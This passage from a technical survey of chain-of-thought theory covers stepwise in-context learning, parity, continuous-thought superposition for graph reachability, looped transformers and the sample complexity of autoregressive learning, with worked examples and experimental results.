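The construction needs slightly more than $\max(d, m)$ examples. Each example shows the value of every hidden unit, so the same examples serve all $m$ regressions in the first step, each with $d$ unknown weights, and the second step is one regression with $m$ unknowns. A direct example shows only one number, $y$, while the network has $dm + m$ weights, and the number of direct examples needed grows at least in proportion to $dm$. For $d = 10$ and $m = 8$, each regression has at most 10 unknowns, while the whole network has 88.

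Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of three sizes on such networks, with up to 100 examples per prompt. For $d = 10$ and $m = 8$ they compared three formats:

| Examples show | Model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input and answer | Answer | Not solved, even with 12 layers |
| Input, step and answer | Answer | Solved with 12 layers |
| Input, step and answer | Step and answer | Solved with 6 layers and about 60 examples |

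Showing the steps reduces the number of examples needed, and writing them out reduces the size of the model needed. About 60 examples were enough when the number of hidden units $m$ was 4, 8 or 16, which fits the prediction that $m$ doesn't matter while it is small. With 64 units, even 100 examples were too few to learn the second step fully. The theory requires only 10 examples for the small sizes, far fewer than 60. Part of the gap may come from the ordinary ReLU in the experiments, which outputs zero for negative inputs and so hides the exact value about half the time.

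The trained models also seemed to filter, since replacing the numbers from other steps with random ones hardly changed their predictions. This matches the construction, but it doesn't show that the models use the same seven-layer circuit.

In another experiment, the task had six steps, each applying one of four fixed matrices. A model trained on chains has to memorise only the four matrices, whereas a model trained on direct pairs would have to memorise all $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations. The model trained on chains could predict accurately from a single worked example, while the model trained on direct pairs did no better than least squares. Here the written steps helped during training as well as in the prompt, because they let the model store the individual matrices and reuse them.

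### The hardest step sets the number of examples

Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, extend the argument to any task whose individual steps are easy to learn. Their algorithm fits a predictor $h$ to each step in turn, using the update

$$h(x) \leftarrow h(x) + \eta \sum_i \big(y_i - h(x_i)\big)\, \phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x) .$$

This is gradient descent for linear regression on fixed features $\phi(x)$ instead of on $x$. An attention layer can compute it because $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)$ measures how similar the example $x_i$ is to the query $x$, as an attention score does.

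Their transformer uses $t$ layers for each of the $K$ steps and answers in one pass of $Kt$ layers. The examples show the steps, but the model doesn't write any out. Yang, Li and Wipf note that writing the steps out might reduce the depth to a constant, using a filter like the one Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues built.

Because every example shows every step, the number of examples needed depends on the hardest step, not on the sum over all steps. If one step needs 200 examples and the others need 10 each, about 200 are enough. Splitting the hardest step into two easier ones would reduce that number far more than splitting any other step.

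Errors can also grow as steps are added. In the simplest case of the bound, the factor by which they can grow doubles with each step, so in a ten-step task each step may need to be about 1,000 times as accurate as the final answer. The theorem therefore treats $K$ as fixed.

Tests on GPT-4o showed both effects. Each task applied a random sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications to a pair of numbers, and the prompt contained ten examples. With one operation per step, the success rate fell from 97% for one operation to 56% for eight. When a single step combined two operations, the success rate was only 35%, lower than for eight steps of one operation each.

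### What "unlearnable" means for parity

The word "unlearnable" in the title refers to parity. Suppose the prompt contains examples of the parity of some hidden set of $n$ bits. Without intermediate steps, the algorithm fits one linear function of $D$ fixed features, with weights of norm at most $B$. For some hidden set, its average error is at least

$$\tfrac12 - B\sqrt{D\,2^{-n}},$$

however many examples it has. With a million features, $B = 100$ and 40 bits, this is about 0.4. With 30 bits the bound is negative and says nothing.

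The intermediate step that makes the task learnable copies the hidden bits and replaces all the others with +1. The second step multiplies everything together. With the hidden set {1, 4, 6, 7}, for example, the bits

$$+1,\,-1,\,-1,\,-1,\,+1,\,-1,\,-1,\,+1 \quad\text{become}\quad +1,\,+1,\,+1,\,-1,\,+1,\,-1,\,-1,\,+1 .$$

Positions 2 and 3 change, which shows that they don't belong to the hidden set. With a dozen or so random examples, this step nearly always reveals the whole set. The second step is then the same function for every task, though the features still have to be able to express it.

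The impossibility result applies only to this family of algorithms, not to parity in general. For example, it doesn't rule out a transformer that carries out Gaussian elimination.

Yang, Li and Wipf also gave GPT-4o 100 examples with ten bits each:

| Hidden bits | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct examples | 69% | 54% | 48% | 52% | 51% |
| Examples with the intermediate step | 95% | 94% | 73% | 58% | 50% |

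With all ten bits hidden, the intermediate step only copies the input, so it can't help. The decline before that point suggests that multiplying many bits became the hardest step.

### What training finds in a one-layer model

For prompts of this kind, the training guarantee comes from Li, Lu and colleagues and their attention-only model.

The data consist of $M$ orthogonal unit vectors called patterns. Each pattern works like a symbol, and each step function turns one symbol into another. Each step of each example is a column vector containing the step's input, its output and a marker for its place in the chain. In the query's column $q$, the output is blank.

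Column $p_i$ gets the attention score $p_i^\top W q$, and training changes only the matrix $W$. The model uses the resulting attention weights to average the outputs in the prompt, then writes the allowed pattern closest to that average.

To answer correctly, the model has to focus its attention on the columns that come from the same step as the query and have the same input. At first these columns receive about $\alpha/K$ of the attention, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of examples whose input matches the query's and $K$ is the number of steps. With three steps and $\alpha = 0.4$, that is 13%. If their scores are 6.5 higher than all the others, their share rises to 99%.

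Li, Lu and colleagues prove that training gets there in two stages. Attention first leaves the columns that belong to other steps. Among the remaining columns, it then concentrates on those whose input matches. Ignoring constants, the number of updates needed for a loss of about $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\frac{K^3}{\alpha^2}\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon} + MK\Big(\frac1\alpha + \frac1\varepsilon\Big)\right].$$

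The first term comes from the first stage. Each update also needs a batch of at least about $1/\varepsilon^2$ training prompts, or $M$ if that is larger. When $\varepsilon$ is already small, halving it doubles the number of updates and quadruples the batch size, so training takes eight times as many prompts. Longer chains also take more training, because each step has its own marker to learn. By contrast, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies learning without prompts and finds that the amount of data needn't grow with the chain's length if every step uses the same rule.

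The trained model also works on new functions and new patterns. It compares the query with the examples instead of storing what each pattern means, so it can match an unfamiliar pattern in the query to the same pattern in an example. The theorem requires each new pattern to overlap sufficiently with the span of the training patterns.

That condition doesn't seem to be quite enough, because the new patterns must also differ from one another within the space. For example, let $a$ be a unit vector inside the space and $b$ a unit vector orthogonal to it. The patterns $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ are orthogonal and both meet the condition, but the trained weights respond almost entirely to the $a$ component, which is the same in both, so they can't distinguish the two patterns.

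### When most of the answers are wrong

The theorem also allows some of the examples in the test prompt to contain mistakes. Li, Lu and colleagues give a two-step case in which direct ICL fails and stepwise prompting succeeds. Call the two patterns A and B. The correct first step leaves the pattern as it is, and the correct second step swaps A and B. The examples follow these rules only some of the time:

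| Step | Input | Share with output A | Share with output B | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60% | 40% | A |
| 1 | B | 40% | 60% | B |
| 2 | A | 40% | 60% | B |
| 2 | B | 80% | 20% | A |

The most common output is right in every row. Now suppose that the query is A, so the correct chain is A → A → B. The examples that start with A split up as follows:

| Chain | Share | Answer |
|---|---|---|
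| A → A → B | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Correct |
| A → A → A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | Wrong |
| A → B → A | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | Wrong |
| A → B → B | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | Correct |

The correct chain is the most common one, but 56% of the answers are A. A model given only inputs and answers therefore outputs A, which is wrong, and adding more examples raises the probability it assigns to A.

When the prompt includes the steps, the model first looks at step 1 of the examples that start with A. Most of them continue with A, so it writes A. It then looks at every example with A as the input to step 2, including those that started with B. Of all these examples, 60% continue with B, so the model writes B, which is the correct answer.

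The third chain in the table shows why this works. It goes wrong at step 1 but applies the second rule correctly, so it is a wrong example for direct ICL but still gives stepwise ICL one useful step.

Li, Lu and colleagues prove that direct ICL needs the correct answer to be the most common answer for every input. If it isn't, the error stays above a constant however many examples the prompt contains. Stepwise prompting needs the correct output to be the most common at every step, and it needs a number of examples proportional to

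$$\frac{\log M}{(\alpha' \tau \rho)^2} .$$

Here $\alpha'$ is the fraction of examples that start from the query's pattern. Among examples that share a starting pattern, some fraction follow the correct chain throughout, and $\tau$ is the lowest such fraction across starting patterns. The margin of the majority is measured by $\rho$, so that a correct output is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ times as common as any wrong one. If half the examples start with A, the two-step case has $\alpha' = \tfrac12$, $\tau = 0.36$ and $\rho = \tfrac13$, and $1/(\alpha'\tau\rho)^2$ is about 278. It would be 4 if the examples contained no mistakes.

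The bound is pessimistic because it counts only examples that match the query from the start. In the two-step case, half of all examples match it at step 2, whatever they started with. A direct calculation shows that if 50 examples match at a step and each is right 60% of the time, the wrong output wins or ties about 10% of the time. With 200 matching examples, this falls to about 0.2%.

### Tests with wrong examples

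Li, Lu and colleagues tested these predictions on three-step tasks with 20 training patterns and 10 new test patterns. The model needed more examples when fewer of them matched the query or more of them contained mistakes. When the most common answer was wrong, direct in-context learning had a high error at every prompt length. Attention went through the two stages described in the proof. In a three-layer model, at least one head in each layer learned the same pattern, and with standard position encodings attention favoured the same columns, but less strongly.

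They also tested GPT-4 on arithmetic with four digits and three operations, using three examples per prompt. In one test, some examples used the wrong first operation and carried its result through the remaining steps. When two of the three examples had this error, GPT-4 was right on 60% of prompts with direct examples and 100% of prompts with step-by-step examples. In another test, the last line of some examples showed the wrong operation but the right result, such as "7 + 2 = 14" where the task was 7 × 2. With step-by-step examples, accuracy was 100% when one example had this error, 56% when two did and 0% when all three did.

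These results agree with the theory's prediction that steps help as long as most examples of each step are right. But each setting used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 can already do arithmetic. It may have used a calculation it learned in training and ignored the wrong examples, which the one-layer model can't do.

### Errors from the prompt and errors from pretraining

A real language model has seen many tasks before it receives a prompt, so the examples may mostly tell it which known task to do. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, build their theory on this idea. Each pretraining document comes from a hidden task $\theta$, which determines how likely every chain of steps is. A perfectly pretrained model then answers a stepwise prompt by averaging over tasks:

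$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta P(\text{answer} \mid \text{query}, \theta)\; P(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) .$$

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. The total error is at most the sum of a prompting error, from having few examples, and a pretraining error, from imperfect training.

The prompting error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda n}$ for $n$ examples, where $\lambda$ measures how different the right task's chains are from those of any task with different answers. On average, each example multiplies the square root of a wrong task's odds against the right one by at most $1-\lambda$, so $n$ examples multiply it by at most $(1-\lambda)^n \le e^{-\lambda n}$. Tasks that reach the same answers by other steps don't add to the error. The bound also grows with the number of wrong tasks, but offsetting a thousandfold increase takes only about $6.9/\lambda$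 more examples.

The majority vote in Li, Lu and colleagues' model also becomes reliable exponentially fast. The main difference is what the model must already have learned. Hu and colleagues require the pretraining tasks to include the right task or one with the same answers. The one-layer model can apply functions that were not in its training data, because it looks up each step in the prompt.

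To bound the pretraining error, Hu and colleagues construct a transformer with a separate block of layers for each step and show that it can approximate the true probabilities closely. Another part of their bound shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$ for $N$ training documents, so halving it takes 16 times as many documents. They assume that pretraining finds the weights that fit the data best. Li, Lu and colleagues prove that gradient descent succeeds, but for a far simpler model.

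Hu and colleagues also prove that, for a perfectly pretrained model, prompts with steps are at least as good as direct prompts on average over all tasks, because extra evidence doesn't make an ideal Bayesian worse on average. Direct prompts can still do better on individual tasks. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on equations such as "Paris + Beijing = 118", in which each city stands for its longitude. With ten examples, it solved 59.5% of 200 equations from direct examples and 81.5% when the examples contained all the relevant steps. When the steps instead gave true but irrelevant demographic facts about the cities, accuracy fell to 2.5%.

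Real models may not average over tasks. An ideal Bayesian would give the same answer regardless of the order of the examples, but Falck and colleagues found that models such as GPT-3.5 don't. Hu and colleagues reply that their theory assumes pretraining data of a particular form, which commercial models may not have had. This defends the theorem but leaves it unclear how much the theorem explains about those models.

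### What the models leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues' model has no feed-forward layer, so it can only average outputs already in the prompt. In the parity and state-tracking proofs, a feed-forward layer or a fixed function computes the next state, but here the examples have to contain it. If the query reaches pattern C at step 2 and no example has C as an input at that step, the model has no correct output to copy. The construction by Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues avoids this problem because it fits a rule that also applies to new inputs, but they didn't prove that training finds this construction.

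All four theories also require the examples to show the steps that the query needs, in the same order. Li, Lu and colleagues' step markers repeat after every $K$ columns, so their theorem doesn't cover a query that needs one more step than the examples show. The four theories don't explain how a model could combine steps from different kinds of examples, or choose useful steps when a prompt has no examples.

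The prompts are also much tidier than natural language. In Li, Lu and colleagues' model, one column holds both a step's input and its output, and the patterns are orthogonal, although test examples may contain some noise. Hu and colleagues treat each step as a single item from a finite list. In ordinary text, a step usually spans many tokens, and the model has to work out where the step begins and ends and which earlier result it uses.

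## Finding paths in a graph

In the tasks so far, the model can work out each next step from the prompt and what it has already written. Searching for a path is harder because several next steps may look equally good until later steps show which one leads to the goal. A model that writes tokens has to pick one and may have to backtrack, while a model that passes vectors from one step to the next can keep track of several options at once.

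A continuous thought is an intermediate step in which the model uses its output vector as the next input without first converting it to a token. The Word RAM construction used such vectors to carry a number from one token to the next. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method for training models to reason this way.

Theorists have studied these models on directed graph reachability. A directed graph has $n$ nodes and $m$ one-way links called edges. The prompt lists the edges, a start node and two candidate nodes. A path leads from the start to exactly one of the candidates, and the model has to identify which.

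### A whole search in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, constructed a two-layer transformer that solves this task with continuous thoughts. Let $R_c$ be the set of nodes within $c$ edges of the start, and let $u_v$ be the vector for node $v$. The model's thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|R_c|}} \sum_{v \in R_c} u_v .$$

A sum of this kind is called a superposition. The node vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, so the dot product of $t_c$ with $u_v$ is positive if the search has reached $v$ and 0 if it hasn't. Each new thought takes one pass through the two layers:

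1. In the prompt, a marker token follows each edge. The first attention layer copies the edge's source and target into separate parts of the marker's vector.
2. In the second layer, the current thought is the query and each edge's source is the key. The thought therefore attends to edges that start from a node it already contains, and it adds their targets to itself.
3. A feed-forward layer removes nodes with a very small weight, which come from stray attention, and gives all the others the same weight. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector.

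For example, a graph might have the edges A → B, A → C, B → C, B → D and E → D, with A as the start and D and E as the candidates.

| Thought | Nodes it contains | Weight of each | Edges it attends to | New nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the start) | A | 1 | A → B, A → C | B, C |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 | A → B, A → C, B → C, B → D | D |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | | |

The search never reaches E, so it never uses the edge E → D. At the end, an answer token compares the last thought with the two candidates. The dot product is 0.5 for D and 0 for E, so the model answers D.

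The number of thoughts needed is at most the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. Zhu and colleagues cite Merrill and Sabharwal's chain of about $n^2$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of nodes, as the best known result for ordinary tokens and a fixed number of layers. Sparse graphs need fewer tokens. Breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of distance from the start, takes about $n + m$ steps on a Word RAM, where $m$ is the number of edges, so the Word RAM simulation solves the task with about $(n+m)\log(n+m)$ tokens. For 1,000 nodes and 3,000 edges, that is roughly 50,000 tokens instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

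No one has proved that tokens need this many steps, and Zhu and colleagues list such a lower bound as an open problem. The comparison also counts a thought and a token as one step each, although a thought can hold far more information. In the construction, every node has its own direction, so the dimension of the vectors grows in proportion to the vocabulary, and one thought records for each node whether the search has reached it. With 1,000 nodes, a thought carries 1,000 bits, while a token that names one node carries about 10.

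### Learning to search from single paths

Coconut trains a model in stages. In stage $c$, the model produces $c$ thoughts and is then trained to predict node $c$ on a shortest path to the right candidate. The training data show only this path, so the model is not explicitly trained to keep other branches open.

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model this way on ProsQA, a set of artificial reasoning questions built from graphs averaging about 23 nodes and 36 edges. It answered almost all test questions correctly. Two-layer models that wrote tokens or answered directly got about 75% right, where guessing gives 50%, and a 12-layer model that wrote tokens got 83%. The token models learned from the same shortest paths, so they had to choose the right branch immediately and had no examples of backtracking.

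In the trained model, the edge markers attended to their source and target nodes, as in the construction. When producing a thought, the model paid almost no attention to edges from nodes it hadn't reached. Among the other edges, it favoured those from the most recently reached nodes, especially the nodes on the path to the answer. This preference remained when the training target was a random node at the right distance instead of the one on the path.

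### Why the vector keeps several branches

*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyses training in a simplified version of the model. It assumes that the first layer already copies the edges correctly. The second layer has linear attention and no feed-forward part, and the analysis reduces what it learns to a single number $\mu$, which measures how strongly a thought attends to an edge that starts from a node in that thought. The training data consist of copies of one graph with shuffled node names, which makes $\mu$ the same for every node.

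Suppose the current thought contains a set $R$ of $K$ nodes with equal weights, and let $\deg(v)$ be the number of edges into $v$ from nodes in $R$. The model's score for $v$ as the next node is

$$\xi_v = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big( [v \in R] + \mu \deg(v) \Big),$$

where the bracket is 1 if $v$ is in $R$ and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the next node on the training path, the loss and the resulting change in $\mu$ are

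$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\xi_p}}{\sum_v e^{\xi_v}}, \qquad \frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt K}\Big(\deg(p) - F(\mu)\Big), \qquad F(\mu) = \frac{\sum_v \deg(v)\, e^{\xi_v}}{\sum_v e^{\xi_v}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. $F(\mu)$ is the average number of incoming edges among the nodes the model predicts. A larger $\mu$ shifts the predictions towards nodes with many incoming edges, so $F$ rises. Training stops changing $\mu$ when $F(\mu)$ equals $\deg(p)$. If no node has more incoming edges than $p$, that never happens, and $\mu$ grows without limit.

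In the five-node example, take the second expansion, with $R$ = {A, B, C} and $p$ = D. C has two incoming edges from $R$, while B and D have one each. Solving $F(\mu) = 1$ gives

$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt 3}{2}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-1/\sqrt 3}\big) \approx 0.39 .$$

The next thought then contains A, B, C and D, but not E, in the proportions 1 : 1.39 : 1.77 : 0.39. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any positive $\mu$ the next thought contains exactly the nodes reachable within one more edge. The trained model therefore finds the same set of nodes as the construction, but with different weights, and in this example the right answer has the smallest weight.

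In a separate prediction stage, the model learns to choose between the candidates. The score for node $v$ is

$$\mu_A \lambda_v + \mu_R\,[v \text{ is a candidate}],$$

where $\lambda_v$ is the weight of $v$ in the last thought. Only the right candidate gets both terms. In the example, D has to beat E, which is a candidate but isn't in the thought, and C, which has a large weight but isn't a candidate. The proof shows that $\mu_A$ and $\mu_R$ both grow without limit while their ratio settles at a fixed value. After rescaling so that C has weight 1 and D has 0.22, training on this graph alone would make $\mu_A$ and $\mu_R$ equal, and D would beat both rivals by the same margin.

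One gap in the argument is that the analysis of each stage starts from a thought with equal weights, although the trained model produces unequal ones.

### Does bounded attention explain the search?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the model keeps several branches because $\mu$ stays bounded. With a very large $\mu$, it would commit to the nodes with the most incoming edges and might drop the right path. To test this, they trained a two-layer model on ProsQA and tracked the gap between its scores for edges from the newest nodes and its scores for all other edges. The gap rose to about 60 and levelled off. The theory predicts unlimited growth under a different loss, which rewards predicting any newly reachable node, and with that loss the gap kept rising to much higher values.

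However, the model trained with this other loss was more accurate, with 99.0% of test answers right against 96.2%, so bounded attention doesn't seem necessary for a good search. The theorem also doesn't seem to explain the plateau, which appeared while the model was learning its first thought. At that step the search has reached only the start node, so each of the start node's neighbours has exactly one incoming edge from $R$, and the theorem predicts unlimited growth under both losses.

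The model learned a reusable step, because after training on one and two thoughts, it also searched correctly on its third and fourth. But training was sensitive to the settings. Halving or doubling the learning rate cut accuracy from 98.8% to about 60%, although longer training made up for the lower rate. A 12-layer model reached 67.4% with the standard settings and 99.6% with a lower learning rate and a longer first stage.

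### Superposition in pretrained models

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition*, tested whether models that had already learned from ordinary text use continuous thoughts in the same way. They removed the thoughts from trained Coconut models and measured accuracy on ProsQA again:

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
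| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models hardly used their thoughts. The final answer was already the strongest node in the first thought, so they had apparently found it in a single pass. The models trained from scratch gave weight to several possible next nodes, as the theory predicts. Their accuracy without thoughts was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the drop may come from a kind of input they never saw in training.

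Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to commit to one token. They fed equal mixtures of several token vectors into Pythia-1B, an open language model, and its predictions narrowed to almost a single token in the last layers. Checkpoints saved during pretraining showed that this tendency developed gradually.

Width mattered more than depth for models trained from scratch. Of two models with about 15 million weights each, one with 2 layers and vectors of length 768 reached 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and vectors of length 320 reached 72.4%. This fits the construction, which needs a separate direction for every node.

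*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports a different result for language models trained with another method. On school word problems with several valid solutions, the latent steps showed evidence of three to four solution paths on average. This doesn't directly conflict with the finding from removing the thoughts, because that test measures whether the model needs them, not what the vectors contain.

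### Paths in trees, one edge at a time

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a training guarantee for path finding in separate steps on trees. The model is a one-layer transformer without a feed-forward part. The prompt lists a tree's edges in random order, its root, and a goal node at the end of a branch.

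Going from the goal up to the root is easy, because every node has only one parent. One attention head finds the edge whose lower end is the current node and copies it out. Going down from the root is harder, because a node can have several children and only one leads to the goal. The model therefore writes the upward path first and then reverses it, which takes two heads.

In an example tree, node 1 is the root and has children 2 and 3, and node 2 has children 4 and 5. The goal is node 4.

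| Step | Current node | What the first head retrieves | Pair written | Direction marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Edge 2 → 4 from the prompt | 4, 2 | Up |
| 2 | 2 | Edge 1 → 2 from the prompt | 2, 1 | Up |
| 3 | 1 | The pair (2, 1) from step 2 | 1, 2 | Down |
| 4 | 2 | The pair (4, 2) from step 1 | 2, 4 | Down |

The second head writes the direction marker and changes it when the current node matches the root. The marker makes the first head give more weight to edges from the prompt on the way up and to pairs the model wrote earlier on the way down. At step 4, the prompt lists both 4 and 5 as children of node 2, but the model has written only the pair with 4.

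Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution when all trainable weights start at zero. The training trees are perfect binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children, and the node names are random. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of updates needed to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$ for the upward path and as $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ for the full task.

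During training, the model reads the correct earlier steps, but the guarantee also covers new trees of other shapes, where the model reads its own output instead. In experiments, the loss fell to almost zero on 1,024 random trees whose nodes had up to three children.

The proof relies on orthogonal node vectors, exact averages over all training trees and fixed value matrices. Training changes the attention matrices only in blocks that compare the right parts of the vectors. The model outputs each step as a vector and never rounds it to a token, although the vector approaches an exact pair of nodes as training continues.

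In a tree, the upward path never branches, so the model doesn't have to search. In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so a model working backwards from the goal has to choose among them or try them in turn. Superposition addresses this problem, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### When vectors or repeated layers are stronger

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares CoT with continuous thoughts and with looped transformers, which reapply the same layers to the whole text before writing anything.

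They describe a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which depend on others. A chain of tokens can do one calculation per token, so its length is proportional to the size of the network. The alternatives can do all the calculations at one depth at once, if their vectors are wide enough, so they need a number of iterations proportional to the network's depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only 10 rounds.

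Xu and Sato prove a separation using the classes TC$^k$, which are like TC0 except that circuit depth can grow in proportion to $\log^k n$, where $n$ is now the input length. Continuous thoughts and looped transformers solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$ when they have log-precision, polynomial width and a number of iterations that grows in proportion to $\log^k n$.

Transformers that use $\log^k n$ chain-of-thought tokens can only solve problems in TC$^{k-1}$, even with polynomial width. The proof divides the chain into blocks of $\log n$ tokens, each short enough for a constant-depth circuit to simulate.

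Vectors and loops are therefore strictly stronger at these lengths if TC$^{k-1}$ and TC$^k$ differ, which nobody has proved. For $k = 1$, they differ under the usual assumption that TC$^0$ ≠ NC$^1$. The theorem allows a different model for each input length. It also applies only to chains whose length is a power of $\log n$, so it doesn't show that reachability needs close to $n^2$ tokens.

Reachability is in TC$^1$, so a number of loops proportional to $\log n$ is enough. The model doubles the length of the known paths in each round. After ten rounds, it has found every pair of nodes connected by up to 1,024 edges, whereas Zhu and colleagues' search needs a separate thought for each edge of distance. The doubling method needs more width, because it tracks ordered pairs of nodes, and 1,000 nodes form a million of them.

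In Xu and Sato's experiments on graphs of size 32, a looped transformer reached 95.8% accuracy with 4 loops and 99.0% with 6. CoT reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. These CoT models learned from the steps of an explicit algorithm, so CoT can work well on reachability if the training data include the search. Each loop takes more computation than generating a token because it recomputes every position in the text.

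CoT can be stronger than latent reasoning when a task benefits from randomness. Xu and Sato consider approximate counting, such as estimating how many inputs make a logical formula true. A model that samples tokens can run random trials and average the results, while their latent models compute deterministically between output tokens. CoT is therefore stronger if some counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. That condition conflicts with the common conjecture that randomness doesn't let polynomial-time algorithms solve more problems. The advantage comes from the random choices, so a latent model with its own source of random bits might match it.

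The advantage of loops also depends on width. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) moves the steps of a Turing machine simulation from tokens into loops, while keeping the number of learned weights and their precision fixed. It starts from Qian Li and Wang's construction, which stores the machine's memory in queues. If the model applies its layers $L$ times per token, each token covers $L$ steps of the simulation, so the chain and the stretch of text attention must cover both become $L$ times shorter.

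The total computation and stored data stay the same. For a machine with a million memory cells, one version of the construction cuts the chain from about 1,000 tokens per machine step to about one, ignoring constants, but each token then takes about 1,000 loops.

The main difficulty is that each loop can read only what earlier positions stored during the same loop. With three loops per token, a symbol that the simulation needs six steps later is two tokens back in the right loop, but one needed five steps later would be in the wrong loop. Zhou and Lu therefore choose the queue lengths so that every symbol the model needs is a whole number of tokens back.

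The theorem assumes that the input is already in the model's stored data in the right arrangement, and it doesn't count the work of putting it there. It also limits $L$ according to the machine's memory.

Zhou and Lu make no claim about training, but they point out that the written chain contains only every $L$-th state, so ordinary next-token training gives no direct signal about the steps in between. Implicit CoT avoided this problem on parity because its training data initially included the intermediate answers.

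## How much step-by-step data a learner needs

In statistical learning theory, researchers study how many examples are needed to rule out the wrong models, regardless of the search method. This question is separate from whether suitable weights exist and whether gradient descent finds them. Joshi and colleagues worked out a version of it for CoT.

In this setup, the learner knows a class $F$ of possible next-token rules, one of which produced the training data. Applying that rule repeatedly to a random prompt generates $T$ tokens, the last of which is the answer. After training on $m$ examples, the learner should, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$, give wrong answers to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new prompts from the same source. Some learners see the whole chain during training, while others see only prompts and answers.

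Suppose first that $F$ is finite. A rule that gives wrong answers to more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Adding this up over all the rules in $F$ shows that the learner can safely pick any rule that fits the data if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|F| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} .$$

The formula doesn't include the length of the chain, because the same rule produces every token. With $2^{1000}$ possible rules and $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, about 70,000 examples are enough, whether the chain has ten steps or ten million. If each of 100 steps had its own rule, there would be $|F|^{100}$ combinations and the formula would give about 7 million examples.

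This argument works equally well without the steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) finds the same for rules that choose each token at random. For a finite class, its error bound is the same whether learners see the full chain or only the final token.

### Visible steps and hidden steps

Seeing the steps starts to matter when the class is infinite, as it is for rules with real-valued weights. Learning theorists then measure its size by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For binary tokens, Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to $d \log T$ if the steps are visible and to $dT$ if they are hidden.

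The difference comes from the number of texts on which the learner has to compare rules. With visible steps, $m$ chains contain $mT$ partial texts, and a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(emT/d)^d$ patterns on them, a number whose logarithm grows as $d \log T$. With hidden steps, the rule could have produced any of $2^T$ chains after each prompt, so $2^T$ replaces $T$ in the bound and the logarithm grows as $dT$.

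Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, describe a simple class for which hiding the steps increases the data needed by this much. Each rule has a secret, infinite string of bits. If the text so far is the beginning of that string, the rule writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. The class has a VC dimension of only 1.

Suppose the secret string starts with 100 zeros, the chains have 100 steps, and the prompts consist of between 1 and 100 zeros. The answer to a prompt of $i$ zeros is bit $100 + i$ of the secret string. These 100 answers are unrelated, so a learner that sees only answers has to be shown the answer to every prompt. A learner that also sees the steps needs only the chain that follows 100 zeros, because it lists bits 101 to 200, which are the answers to all 100 prompts.

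For hidden steps, Hanneke and colleagues also prove that almost any growth rate between constant and linear, such as $\sqrt T$, occurs for some class. For visible steps, their bound does not depend on $T$, but it has an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than $d$. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also gives a bound that does not depend on $T$, for classes that meet a stricter condition than finite VC dimension.

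*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gives a method that reaches the best possible rate for binary tokens, which is proportional to $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. The method draws random samples from the training chains, finds a rule that fits each sample, and chooses every token by a majority vote of the rules. For 1,000 steps and $\delta = 1\%$, it needs 18 rules. The paper cites a proof by Li that for some classes a single fitting rule can't avoid the factor $\log T$, because it may make an error somewhere in a long chain. Different rules tend to err at different steps, so most of them are right at each step.

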